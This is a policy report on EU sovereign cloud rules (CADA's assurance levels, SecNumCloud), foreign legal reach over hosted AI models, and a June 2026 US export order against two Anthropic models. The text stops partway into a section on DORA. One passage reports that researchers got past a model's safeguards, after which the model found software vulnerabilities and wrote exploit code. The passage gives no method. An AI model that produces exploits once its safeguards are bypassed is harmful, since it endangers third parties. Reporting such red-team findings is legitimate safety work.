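# Whether sovereign hosting requirements make frontier model deployment safer or more fragile

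## What do sovereign hosting requirements ask for, and what does it take to host a frontier model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. Few users hold a copy of one. Most send their text over the network to a data centre, where the model runs on specialised chips and sends back an answer. Running a trained model is called inference. The data centre often belongs to a hyperscaler, one of the very large global cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google.

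A sovereign hosting requirement is a law, procurement rule or certification condition that obliges a service to keep its location, operators or owners within a given jurisdiction. Supporters hope such rules will protect users from foreign governments and from dependence on a few dominant vendors. Critics say the rules split up scarce security expertise and give up the spare capacity of global clouds. The largest current attempt is the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (CADA, 2026), a proposed EU regulation. The Commission justifies it by pointing out that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market and that the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022.

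### Four meanings of "sovereign"

Suppose a hospital in Lyon uses a model to summarise patients' letters, and its director wants the service to be "sovereign". That could mean four things.

Sovereign hosting requirements may specify where data are kept. Data residency means storing, and sometimes processing, data in a chosen place, often by contract. Data localization is a legal duty to keep data in a country, and "hard" localization also forbids sending copies abroad. If a residency contract covers only storage, a model in Virginia may still process data stored in Frankfurt.

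A rule on the location of computing closes that gap by requiring the chips to be in the territory too. It does not stop an engineer overseas with an administrator's password from reading data on a machine in Frankfurt or switching the machine off. To prevent that, the director needs a rule about where the operators live or which passport they hold. Even if all the staff are local, a foreign parent company has to obey the courts and ministries of its own country, which is why the most demanding rules concern ownership.

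Vendors use "sovereign cloud" for services that meet any of these demands, so a buyer can learn very little from the label alone. The term generally refers to a cloud marketed or certified as legally or technically separate from foreign control.

### CADA's four assurance levels

CADA would sort cloud services into four grades, called Union assurance levels. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) lists the criteria, and a service that fails a lower level cannot hold a higher one.

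Level 1 mostly concerns location. The provider must be legally established in the Union and keep its infrastructure and customer data there, including metadata and telemetry (the usage reports that software sends back automatically). A public body can waive both location rules, but only explicitly. Support staff may work outside the Union as long as the provider can trace and govern what they do. Foreign-controlled providers must also guarantee that no law in their home country requires them to report software vulnerabilities to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, since a government with early notice could exploit the flaws itself. Providers assess themselves against level 1 and publish a statement of conformity, which suffices in every member state for small and medium-sized firms.

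Level 2 also requires staff and subcontractors to be in the Union and bars technical support from outside it. The buyer can insist on Union citizens. An independent auditor checks the service, with a review every year, and the provider needs a European cybersecurity certificate of at least "substantial" grade. (The EU has not yet adopted the certification scheme for clouds, so national schemes would be used instead.) The provider must also keep a full inventory of its software components and have the source code of security-relevant foreign components audited. It must block any remote feature that a vendor could use to tamper with the service, and have a plan for moving away from a vendor if the vendor fails or a foreign state imposes restrictions.

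Level 2 still allows foreign ownership if the provider can demonstrate that its legal, technical and organisational measures prevent foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service. The provider must also show that its owner cannot make it apply foreign sanctions or embargoes that have no basis in EU or national law. It is hard to see how a subsidiary could prove this while its parent remains subject to the foreign law. The Commission seems to share this doubt, since its recitals dismiss the tailored "sovereign" versions that cloud companies already sell on the grounds that foreign law still applies to them.

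Level 3 bars foreign states and foreign companies from controlling the provider or its subcontractors. Staff must be Union citizens, with security clearance if they handle classified information. The Commission could make an exception for providers from "associated" countries. (The annex cites Article 19 for this power, but it is in Article 18.) To qualify, a country needs an EU decision that its data protection is adequate, a market open to EU clouds and equal access to public contracts. It must also have no measures to compel a provider to degrade or interrupt a service or to enforce an embargo. The United States would probably struggle to pass this last test, because it covers the powers a government has, whether or not it has used them.

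Level 4 removes the exception and raises the certificate to "high". It also adds a requirement that the four meanings above don't cover. The provider must show that no foreign state or company has effective control over the design, development, maintenance or evolution of its software components. Effective control includes the power to influence maintenance priorities and security fixes. The buyer can also no longer waive the requirement to keep data in the Union when a risk assessment marks them as sensitive.

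The Commission left hardware out of scope at all four levels, so the servers must be in the Union but their chips can come from anywhere. No level has a criterion for the security of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, or for preventing misuse by customers. The text also leaves open whether weights count as software. The annex takes its definition of software from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers computer code, and weights are not obviously code. If they count, level 4 excludes every American frontier model, no matter how a European company hosts it; otherwise, a level 4 cloud could serve one. The Commission would have the power to amend the annexes and a duty to review them at least every 18 months.

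From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train or fine-tune an AI system that a foreign company operates, and such data may not leave the Union at all. The Commission suggests audit evidence for this that includes contract terms limiting processing to delivery of the service and ruling out use of the data to improve it. A model developer that reads customers' requests to catch abuse, and then uses what it finds to improve its filters, would have to argue that this is part of delivery.

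### Whom CADA would bind, and where it stands

The duties fall on public buyers. Within a year of CADA's entry into force, and every two years after that, member states and EU institutions would assess which of their activities help to preserve public order, in fields such as energy, health, justice and defence. Those activities would need level 2, 3 or 4. If an assessment meant changing provider, the move could take at most 12 months. Every other public body would need level 1. The Commission expects most public services will not need the top levels, and it could overrule an assessment it finds too lax. A buyer could depart from the rules in exceptional cases, for example if no recognised service can do the job or the cost would be disproportionate.

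Under the proposal, private companies in critical sectors may make similar assessments, and the Commission could later require some of them to. According to Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements*, the telecoms lobby Connect Europe likes the general direction of the European Parliament's draft report but objects to compulsory sovereignty rules for private operators of critical services.

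None of this is law yet. The Commission published the proposal on 3 June 2026, and Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must still agree on a text. In July the Socialists and Democrats chose Nicola Zingaretti to follow the proposal for their group, according to Magenta's *Zingaretti appointed S&D rapporteur on the European regulation on cloud computing* (2026). Parliament had its draft report by November, and Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) covered members who wanted greater European control over essential technologies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still classed the act as legislation in progress. The rules would apply only a year after they enter into force, so they will not bind a public buyer before late 2027.

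Nine days after publication, a leading American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was suddenly suspended. Mondaq's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* argues that this gave the sovereignty agenda a weight that no policy paper could have. The European Parliamentary Research Service records that companies, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory. Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, think it will probably preserve the status quo, because the Commission treats dependence on foreign suppliers as an information security problem. Both complaints can be right, since levels 1 and 2 leave room for the hyperscalers, while levels 3 and 4 mostly exclude them. How much changes therefore depends on how many activities each government places in the upper levels. The law firm Covington, on its blog Inside Global Tech, expects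 governments to differ on this, and some authorities to delay moving to the cloud until it is settled.

### France's SecNumCloud, and China

France already has a working version of the upper levels. SecNumCloud, a certification that the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI grants to cloud services, combines security requirements with strict data localization and limits on foreign ownership, according to Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*. The current version, 3.2, dates from 2022 and includes explicit criteria for immunity from foreign laws such as the US CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American providers wherever the data are stored. Certification is voluntary for providers, but a French law, the SREN Act, requires the state to use a service immune from such laws for cloud projects with sensitive data, which in practice means a SecNumCloud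 one.

The French companies S3NS and Bleu use technology supplied by Google and Microsoft respectively, and ANSSI has acknowledged that French legal status does not end such a company's technical dependence on its American supplier. CADA's software criterion at level 4 addresses this dependence. The member states had earlier failed to agree on sovereignty criteria for the EU's cloud certification scheme, and the criteria were dropped from the draft. CADA would bring them back as binding law.

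China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires operators of critical infrastructure to store personal information and important data inside mainland China and to pass a security assessment before sending them abroad. Foreign cloud providers serve Chinese customers through local operators. For example, the Chinese company 21Vianet runs Microsoft's Azure there.

### What a hosted model consists of

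All these rules developed around ordinary cloud services, which store files and run programs. A hosted frontier model has six parts that somebody must supply and control, and some have no close equivalent in an ordinary cloud.

Hosting a frontier model first requires its weights, because anyone with a copy and suitable chips can run the model. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive.

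The chips are far less portable. To answer requests, the operator loads all the weights into the memory of AI accelerators. At 192 gigabytes per chip, a typical figure for recent hardware, the weights in this example fill 1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2 chips, so the operator needs at least six. A standard server with eight such chips has 1,536 gigabytes, which leaves about 536 for the working memory of live conversations. One server can therefore run the model for a modest number of users, and more users require more servers. A service that must survive a fire or a power cut also needs a second server in another building. Small models need much less and can run on an ordinary computer.

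The serving software spreads the model across the chips, groups requests for speed and keeps customers' conversations apart. Other systems handle login, billing and licence checks. These can run in another country even when every chip is local, and the service may stop if the link to them breaks.

Developers use safeguards to limit misuse. They train the model to refuse some requests, run smaller models called classifiers that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and employ people who review usage for suspicious patterns, such as one account splitting an attack into many innocent-looking questions. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights, and someone who has the weights can remove them with further training.

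The logs record each user's prompts, when they were sent, and the model's answers. Anyone spying on users would look at these logs first, as would an investigator trying to find someone misusing the model.

The last part is the stream of updates: new model versions, security patches, retuned classifiers and recalls of models that turn out to be dangerous. Whoever sends the updates can also withhold them or secretly add something to them.

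### Five ways to host one

A customer who wants local control can choose among roughly five arrangements. The lightest is a regional endpoint, where the provider runs the model in its own data centre in the region and promises by contract to keep data there. In a provider-run sovereign region, the provider builds a separate cloud with its own login systems, local staff and a local subsidiary. In the partner model, a local company owns the site and operates the foreign provider's software under licence, as S3NS and Bleu do in France. A disconnected, or air-gapped, deployment runs on infrastructure with no link to the provider's network. In the fifth arrangement, the customer runs an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, on its own or rented machines.

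The table below shows the usual division of control. "Provider" means the model's developer together with the cloud company that sells it. Contracts vary, so individual entries may differ.

| Part | Regional endpoint | Provider-run sovereign region | Cloud run by a local partner | Disconnected deployment | Locally run open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Provider | Provider, with a copy in the region | Provider owns them; partner houses a copy | Provider owns them; customer houses a copy | Customer, like anyone else who downloads them |
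| AI chips | Provider | Provider's local subsidiary | Partner | Usually the customer | Customer or its chosen host |
| Serving software | Provider | Provider | Provider writes it; partner runs it | Provider writes it; customer runs it | Customer, often with open-source tools |
| Safeguards | Provider | Provider, through local staff | Provider designs them; partner sees the traffic | Whatever the provider shipped; customer runs them | Customer, who can remove them |
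| Logs | Provider, stored in the region | Provider's local staff | Partner | Customer | Customer |
| Updates | Provider, at any time | Provider, through local staff | Provider issues them; partner installs them | Provider issues them; customer carries them in | Developer publishes them; customer decides |

The customer gains more control from left to right, along with more responsibility. A customer who gains the logs and the off-switch must also handle patching and monitor for abuse, whether or not it has the staff. Confidential computing might make it a little easier to divide these responsibilities between customer and developer. It uses hardware that keeps data and weights encrypted in memory and lets outsiders verify what code is running, so a developer could, in principle, protect its weights on chips that someone else owns.

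On a plain reading of CADA, a regional endpoint can reach level 1 if the provider sells it through an EU establishment. A provider-run sovereign region is meant to reach level 2, and an American one could go higher only if the Commission named the United States an associated country. A partner cloud might reach level 3, but its auditors would have to check more than who owns its shares. The suggested evidence also covers influence through commercial and financial links, and a licence for the entire software stack is quite a strong commercial link. Level 4 looks out of reach while the software remains American. A ministry that runs a model on its own servers buys no cloud service, so the levels may not apply to it.

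### Safer in what respect, and for whom

This report defines "safer" and "more fragile" in terms of four outcomes, which cover most of what people on either side of the debate care about.

User data is confidential when nobody reads prompts, answers or logs without the user's permission. This applies to foreign intelligence services, criminals, the provider's staff and the user's own government.

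Continuity of service means that the model keeps answering at the expected quality. Both a faulty update and a deliberate cut-off by a foreign ministry can interrupt it. Spare capacity elsewhere helps against the first, while not depending on other countries helps against the second. Concentration risk is the risk that many users lose service at once because they depend on the same few suppliers. A related risk is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate systems, such as ten national clouds that all run the same vendor's software.

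Good custody of model weights means that no unauthorised person can copy them. Each new site that holds a copy needs its own security, and a theft from the weakest site is as bad as a theft from the strongest, because nobody can undo the theft.

Good control of misuse means someone can detect harmful use, such as building malware with the model, stop the user, and repair or withdraw the model if its safeguards fail.

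CADA addresses two of the four, confidentiality and continuity. Governments would have to weigh the sensitivity of their data, unlawful foreign access to it and disruption of service. The recitals also list "misuse" as a risk, but the Commission means sabotage, manipulation and remote control by a foreign supplier, not misuse of the model by a customer.

The answer also depends on whose interests are considered. Four parties have a stake: the user, the host state, the provider, and third parties who don't use the model but could be harmed by what others do with it. Their interests do not always coincide. A disconnected deployment in a defence ministry gives the host state confidentiality and protection from a foreign cut-off. But the provider has another copy of its weights to protect, in a building it cannot inspect, and third parties lose the provider's abuse team as a check on what the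 ministry's staff do with the model.

The interests of the user and the host state can also differ. Hosting in France removes a threat for a French hospital worried about American subpoenas. But if a journalist's own government wants to read her prompts, the same rule in her country moves her logs from a safer foreign data centre to one within reach of the police.

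## Can a foreign government still read the data or cut off the model?

The director of the Lyon hospital might fear that American officials could read the patients' letters or stop the model from answering. To read the letters, they need a company that has access to the data and must obey them. To stop the model, they only need to block the supply of something it depends on, such as a login system, a licence or the weights. Encryption can help keep the letters private, but it doesn't prevent a cutoff.

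### How American law reaches a data centre in Frankfurt

The CLOUD Act grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. American prosecutors served the company with a warrant for them in 2013. Microsoft refused, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant did not reach data stored abroad. Congress passed the Act in March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule. It requires providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether they store it inside or outside the United States.

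Suppose the hospital uses a regional endpoint in Frankfurt, and an American prosecutor believes its logs contain evidence of fraud. To get the content of messages, the prosecutor must show an American judge probable cause and obtain a warrant, then serve it on the cloud company in the United States. Nobody in Germany or France has to approve. The company must then determine whether it controls the logs. It probably does if an engineer in Virginia can retrieve them or head office can order a subsidiary to.

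The company may still object that European law forbids the transfer. Congress created a specific procedure for that objection, but only for countries that have signed an agreement with Washington under the act, as Britain and Australia have. The EU has been negotiating one on and off since 2019, but Propp (2026), in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act*, reports that the talks have stalled under the second Trump administration. The company therefore depends on the judge's general willingness to weigh one country's law against another's. If the judge upholds the warrant, the company must hand over the logs, and a separate order can forbid it to tell the hospital. All this assumes that the act covers a company selling access to a model, which seems likely because it covers firms that offer the public storage or processing over a network.

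Intelligence agencies use a different law, section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify, for up to a year at a time, the kinds of foreign intelligence they want. A special court reviews the certifications and the procedures for choosing targets and handling the collected data, but analysts choose individual targets without its approval. A target must be a foreigner whom the analysts reasonably believe to be outside the United States, but doesn't have to be suspected of a crime. The government then sends an American provider a secret directive to hand over the target's communications. A French diplomat who drafts negotiating positions with a hosted model would be an obvious target. The hospital's letters probably wouldn't interest the agencies unless a patient was a government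 minister.

Unlike the CLOUD Act, Section 702 does not explicitly address data stored abroad. But the government's power is over the company, so an American provider that can retrieve logs from Frankfurt has little ground for refusing. In 2024 Congress extended the section to firms with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which might include some data-centre operators. The section expires unless Congress renews it (the 2024 renewal ran to April 2026), but directives in force when it expires continue to the end of their term.

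Under both laws, where data is stored matters little, so a regional endpoint offers the hospital no protection. In a provider-run sovereign region, local staff manage access, but an American parent owns their employer, and a judge could well rule that the parent controls the data. A partner such as Bleu or S3NS has no American parent, so an American agency would have to go through the software supplier, which could reach the data only by tampering with an update. With a disconnected deployment or a self-run open-weight model, only the customer holds the logs. Encryption keys held only by the customer can protect stored logs in any of these arrangements, but a model has to work on readable text, so prompts stay exposed while it runs unless the hardware shields its memory.

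Foreign governments can also demand data from European-owned hosts. The French company OVHcloud does business in North America, and Propp notes that it has publicly acknowledged complying with the CLOUD Act and similar foreign laws. Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data for a criminal case. Several EU members, including France, Belgium, Denmark, Ireland and Spain, can also compel companies to produce evidence held abroad.

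### What Microsoft told the French Senate

On 10 June 2025 a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Microsoft France. Heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that the discussion concerned data Microsoft receives from UGAP, which buys for French schools and town halls. Senators asked Anton Carniaux, the company's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French consent. Carniaux said he could not, All About Industries reported. ActuIA records the company's position as "If we are compelled, we provide the data."

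Microsoft also repeated that it would challenge an American demand for European data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. For its Sovereign Public Cloud, Microsoft also promises that data will stay in Europe under European law, that European staff will control operations and access, and that customers will control the encryption, according to BornCity's *Sovereign EU cloud debacle*. Amazon Web Services says it has not disclosed to the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since 2020, when it began publishing the number of such disclosures.

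Carniaux was stating what the law requires, and nothing in the answer suggests that any UGAP data had gone to Washington. The companies' assurances are hard for an outsider to check, because American law lets them report national security demands only in wide numerical bands. A promise to litigate is worth something to a hospital but much less to a foreign ministry, since the directive the ministry should worry about is secret. The Dutch government seems to share this concern. Propp reports that it cited the CLOUD Act when it recently blocked an American takeover of the company that operates the country's national ID system.

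### The prosecutor's mailbox

European worry about cut-offs is more recent, and much of it stems from the sanctions the Trump administration imposed in February 2025 in response to the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. American companies may not provide services to anyone under these sanctions. According to Propp, sanctioned officials lost the use of Visa and Mastercard and of online services such as Amazon, Airbnb and Booking.com.

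In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to Khan's disconnection. Both accounts can be true, since Khan lost his email account while the court kept its service. Who disconnected Khan, and on whose initiative, remains in dispute. Hosting the email in the Netherlands would not have helped, because US sanctions bind the American supplier wherever its servers are.

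### Eighteen days in June 2026

Sanctions name people. A year later the Commerce Department restricted two products.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later found that weaker public models could do the same, but the Trump administration took the finding far more seriously. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's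 most powerful AI* (2026), an official said that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode*, relying on press accounts, says the company had about ninety minutes to decide.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence, until further notice, for each export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) carries the report by Bloomberg, which saw a copy of the letter.

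American export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any company incorporated outside the United States. A "deemed export" is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States, which the rules treat as an export to that person's home country. The letter covered deemed exports too, so it applied to a Canadian in Boston as well as one in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

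Americans could lawfully have kept both models, but Anthropic switched them off for everyone that night because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Checking account holders' passports would have done little to solve the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that many requests reach a model through other companies' internal tools and automated agents, so the provider often can't tell who is asking. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry service also lost the models. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

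### Was it legal?

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tell a single company by private letter that it needs a licence because of the risk that a foreign military intelligence service will get the item. The second rule, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* (2025), covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and a few heavily sanctioned states such as Iran, but not France or Canada. Reviewers must also start from a presumption of refusal, so applying for a licence was not a quick way to restore access.

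Such "is informed" letters are routine for chip sales to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. The more basic legal question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt counts as an export. The cloud industry relied on three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, for the view that remote use of software does not, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that lawmakers thought the government lacked that power.

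The government's best reply may be that access leaks the technology itself through distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can work out the source code from it. Access to the weights, by contrast, fits export law well, according to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay.

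Sovereign hosting can increase Washington's legal power over a model. An American company that answers a French hospital's questions from its own servers has a good argument that it exports nothing. If it ships the weights to Lyon so that the hospital can stop depending on those servers, it has almost certainly exported something, and Washington has more legal power over that shipment than over the remote service.

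No court has resolved any of this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

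### The return, and the reaction in Europe

Access returned in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) adds that Lutnick could change the list at any time and that Fable 5 remained restricted. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). On 30 June, 18 days after the order, a third letter lifted the controls on both models, and users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the Amazon technique and promised to report security risks and work with the government on future releases. Commerce reserved the right to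 reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Kessler later said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit models whose developers skip the voluntary pre-release review.

Christakis recounts that French politicians who usually disagree reacted similarly. Philippe Latombe, an MP who had challenged the EU–US data agreement in court, called the order a clear case of a "kill switch". Jordan Bardella urged support for the French developer Mistral, Bruno Retailleau warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, and Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the order showed the need for technological sovereignty but added that measures should not discriminate against partners.

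Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, thinks the kill-switch reading is wrong. Officials reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone, including Americans, and the models became unavailable in the United States as well as in France. Christakis argues that export control was the strongest legal tool available, and that it happens to distinguish people by nationality. American law offers no obvious way to order a company to stop serving Americans. The emergency economic powers require a foreign threat, and the Defense Production Act deals mainly with making companies produce things.

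This is a persuasive account of the motive on 12 June, but it fits the second half of the episode less well. From 26 June, selected American bodies had Mythos 5 again while Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's international partners, some of whom presumably also defend hospitals and power grids. If Christakis is right about the law, foreign users should be more worried, whatever anyone intended, because the one power Washington could use at short notice applies to them but not to Americans. Anthropic didn't offer an American-only version of Fable 5 in June because it couldn't check users' nationality, but it has a reason to learn how if it expects another such letter.

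### Would local hosting have kept the models running?

Suppose a French public body was using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 under each of the five hosting arrangements when the letter arrived.

| Arrangement | Would the model have kept answering? | Would that have broken US law? |
|---|---|---|
| Regional endpoint | No; the provider switches it off | Yes, if Commerce is right that remote use is an export |
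| Provider-run sovereign region | Only if local staff defied the parent company | Yes on Commerce's reading, for parent and subsidiary |
| Cloud run by a local partner | Probably, until it needed an update or a licence renewal | Unclear |
| Disconnected deployment | Yes | Probably not for continued use; yes for a new copy or an update |
| Locally run open-weight model | Yes, but it would have been another model | No |

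The first row is close to what happened. In the second, the subsidiary's staff could have refused to shut the model off, and it might have run for weeks. But the subsidiary's American parent has billions of dollars at stake in its relations with Washington. The subsidiary is also a foreign person under the rules, so the parent would need a licence to let it have the model.

Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic alone, so a French company operating a partner cloud could have argued that it had no duty to stop serving the model. But its contract would probably have required it to stop if Anthropic told it to, and Commerce could have written to the operator as well, since American export rules still apply to American items abroad. The order also covered transfers of a model between foreign countries and within a single one, according to HealSecurity's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls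 on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, so a French host could not safely have copied the weights to a backup site in Germany or passed them to a second ministry.

A disconnected copy would have been the safest of the four arrangements that use Anthropic's weights, because nobody outside the building could have switched it off. But Anthropic released the models on a Tuesday and received the order that Friday, so the ministry would have benefited only if it had installed the weights within three days. More likely, it would still have been running an older model, which the order didn't affect in any arrangement. Disconnected hosting protects a government from losing the model it already has but doesn't help it get the next one, and a vendor that fears such orders, or the theft of its weights, may be slower to deliver it.

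An open-weight model was the only option in the table that did not depend on American permission. Export rules generally do not cover published software, and nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded. But Anthropic did not publish the weights of Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so a user who chose an open-weight model would have avoided the interruption only by going without both models.

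### CADA level 2 against the June order

Propp reports that CADA's protection against cut-offs starts at level 2, and that the Commission expects about 70% of public contracts to need only level 1 and roughly 20% to need level 2. The proposal would therefore have changed nothing for most public bodies in June.

The level 2 condition on foreign sanctions and embargoes also covers "any equivalent legal or administrative measures". The European Commission doesn't mention export licences by name, but an order that stops supply to every foreigner is surely close enough to an embargo to count. The suggested audit evidence is stricter than the criterion. It should show that the provider is "unable to comply, legally, technically and operationally" with a request to disrupt the service. A regional endpoint for Fable 5 would clearly have failed this test. A sovereign region might have passed the technical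 and operational parts if its local staff held the weights and every key. To pass the legal part, the parent company would have had to give up the right to withdraw the model, and American law probably wouldn't let it keep that promise after a letter like Lutnick's.

The conditions also leave a gap because they bind only the cloud provider and its subcontractors. If Anthropic runs the model for the cloud company, it probably counts as a subcontractor and has to meet them. If it licenses the weights to a cloud, it looks more like a software supplier, provided that weights count as software. The main protection would then be the plan that level 2 requires for migrating away from foreign software, which allows for the original product becoming unavailable. The evidence for the plan should include a tested alternative, or at least a fallback that keeps a minimum of functions working.

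Such a plan would have worked in June at fairly low cost. A hospital that had rehearsed a switch to Claude Opus 4.8 could have been summarising letters again that evening. An order against the whole company would have blocked that fallback, so a sensible plan would use a second vendor, preferably from another country.

Compelled access is also a problem for Level 2. The audit evidence includes proof that the provider will tell the public body about any foreign request for its data and confirm that it refused. An American-owned provider under a secret FISA directive can't lawfully do that. ICLE, a think tank critical of the proposal, argues that no provider of major cloud or AI services can credibly promise freedom from foreign leverage at the highest levels, because that depends heavily on who controls the chips, software, models and facilities.

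The United States already uses chips as an instrument of this kind. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Over the summer, Commerce's authority over remote access to a model had been uncertain. The new rule regulates remote access to computing through the hardware, where Commerce's authority is much better established. A European-owned cloud with American chips and a large Chinese customer would have to take the rule into account, and CADA would not help, since the Commission left hardware out of all four levels.

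### When the government fears its own vendor

In February 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic, an American company, a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the department use Claude for autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Axios observed that from June, another department considered Anthropic's newest models too dangerous for foreigners, even as the Pentagon considered the company too dangerous for the government's own use.

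On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

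The US military feared that an American vendor could restrict or alter a model it relied on, even though the company was subject to American courts, kept its servers in the United States, and would pass nearly any location or ownership test Washington might write. This argument deserves to be taken seriously even if one suspects the Pentagon's motives, as the California court did. European governments have the same fear about American vendors, and also worry that a foreign state might order the change. In CADA, only the level 4 criterion on who controls the software's development comes close to addressing this problem. Running a disconnected copy would stop the vendor from changing a model in use, but the model would keep the behaviour its developer trained into it, including any refusals.

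## Do the requirements reduce dependence on a few vendors?

A vendor can stop serving its customers without a government order, for example because of a faulty update, bankruptcy or a data centre fire. The harm to society depends on how many customers rely on that vendor and how quickly they can switch to another. Financial supervisors have studied this problem in cloud services for longer than anyone else, because banks moved onto the same few clouds and a bank that cannot make payments soon causes trouble for other banks.

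### How supervisors break down the risk

When a bank uses a model to screen card payments for fraud, supervisors want to know how critical the model is, meaning what breaks when it stops, and how soon. A bank could manage for a week without a model that drafts its marketing emails, but without fraud screening it must block payments or let fraudulent ones through within minutes. Supervisors also want to know how replaceable the supplier is. Connecting another developer's model may take an afternoon, but the bank then has to check that the new model doesn't flag thousands of honest customers. Finally, they count the firms that share the supplier, because losing fraud screening at forty banks at once would stop shops across the country from taking cards, while losing it at one small bank would mainly affect that bank's customers.

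A supplier endangers the whole system only if it does badly on all of these criteria. For example, every bank in Europe could buy its marketing emails from one company without worrying supervisors.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, has begun to apply this scheme to AI. The FSB (2025) proposed indicators that authorities could track, and its case study of the AI supply chain covered financial firms' reliance on a few suppliers of hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models. In 2024 the FSB also listed market correlations among the risks of AI. Firms that rely on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, for example by all selling the same bonds. Hosting rules can't reduce that risk, because a model gives the same bad advice wherever it is hosted.

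### What DORA demands of banks

The EU turned this analysis into law with the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022). It has applied since January 2025 and covers the information and communication technology (ICT) services that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy.

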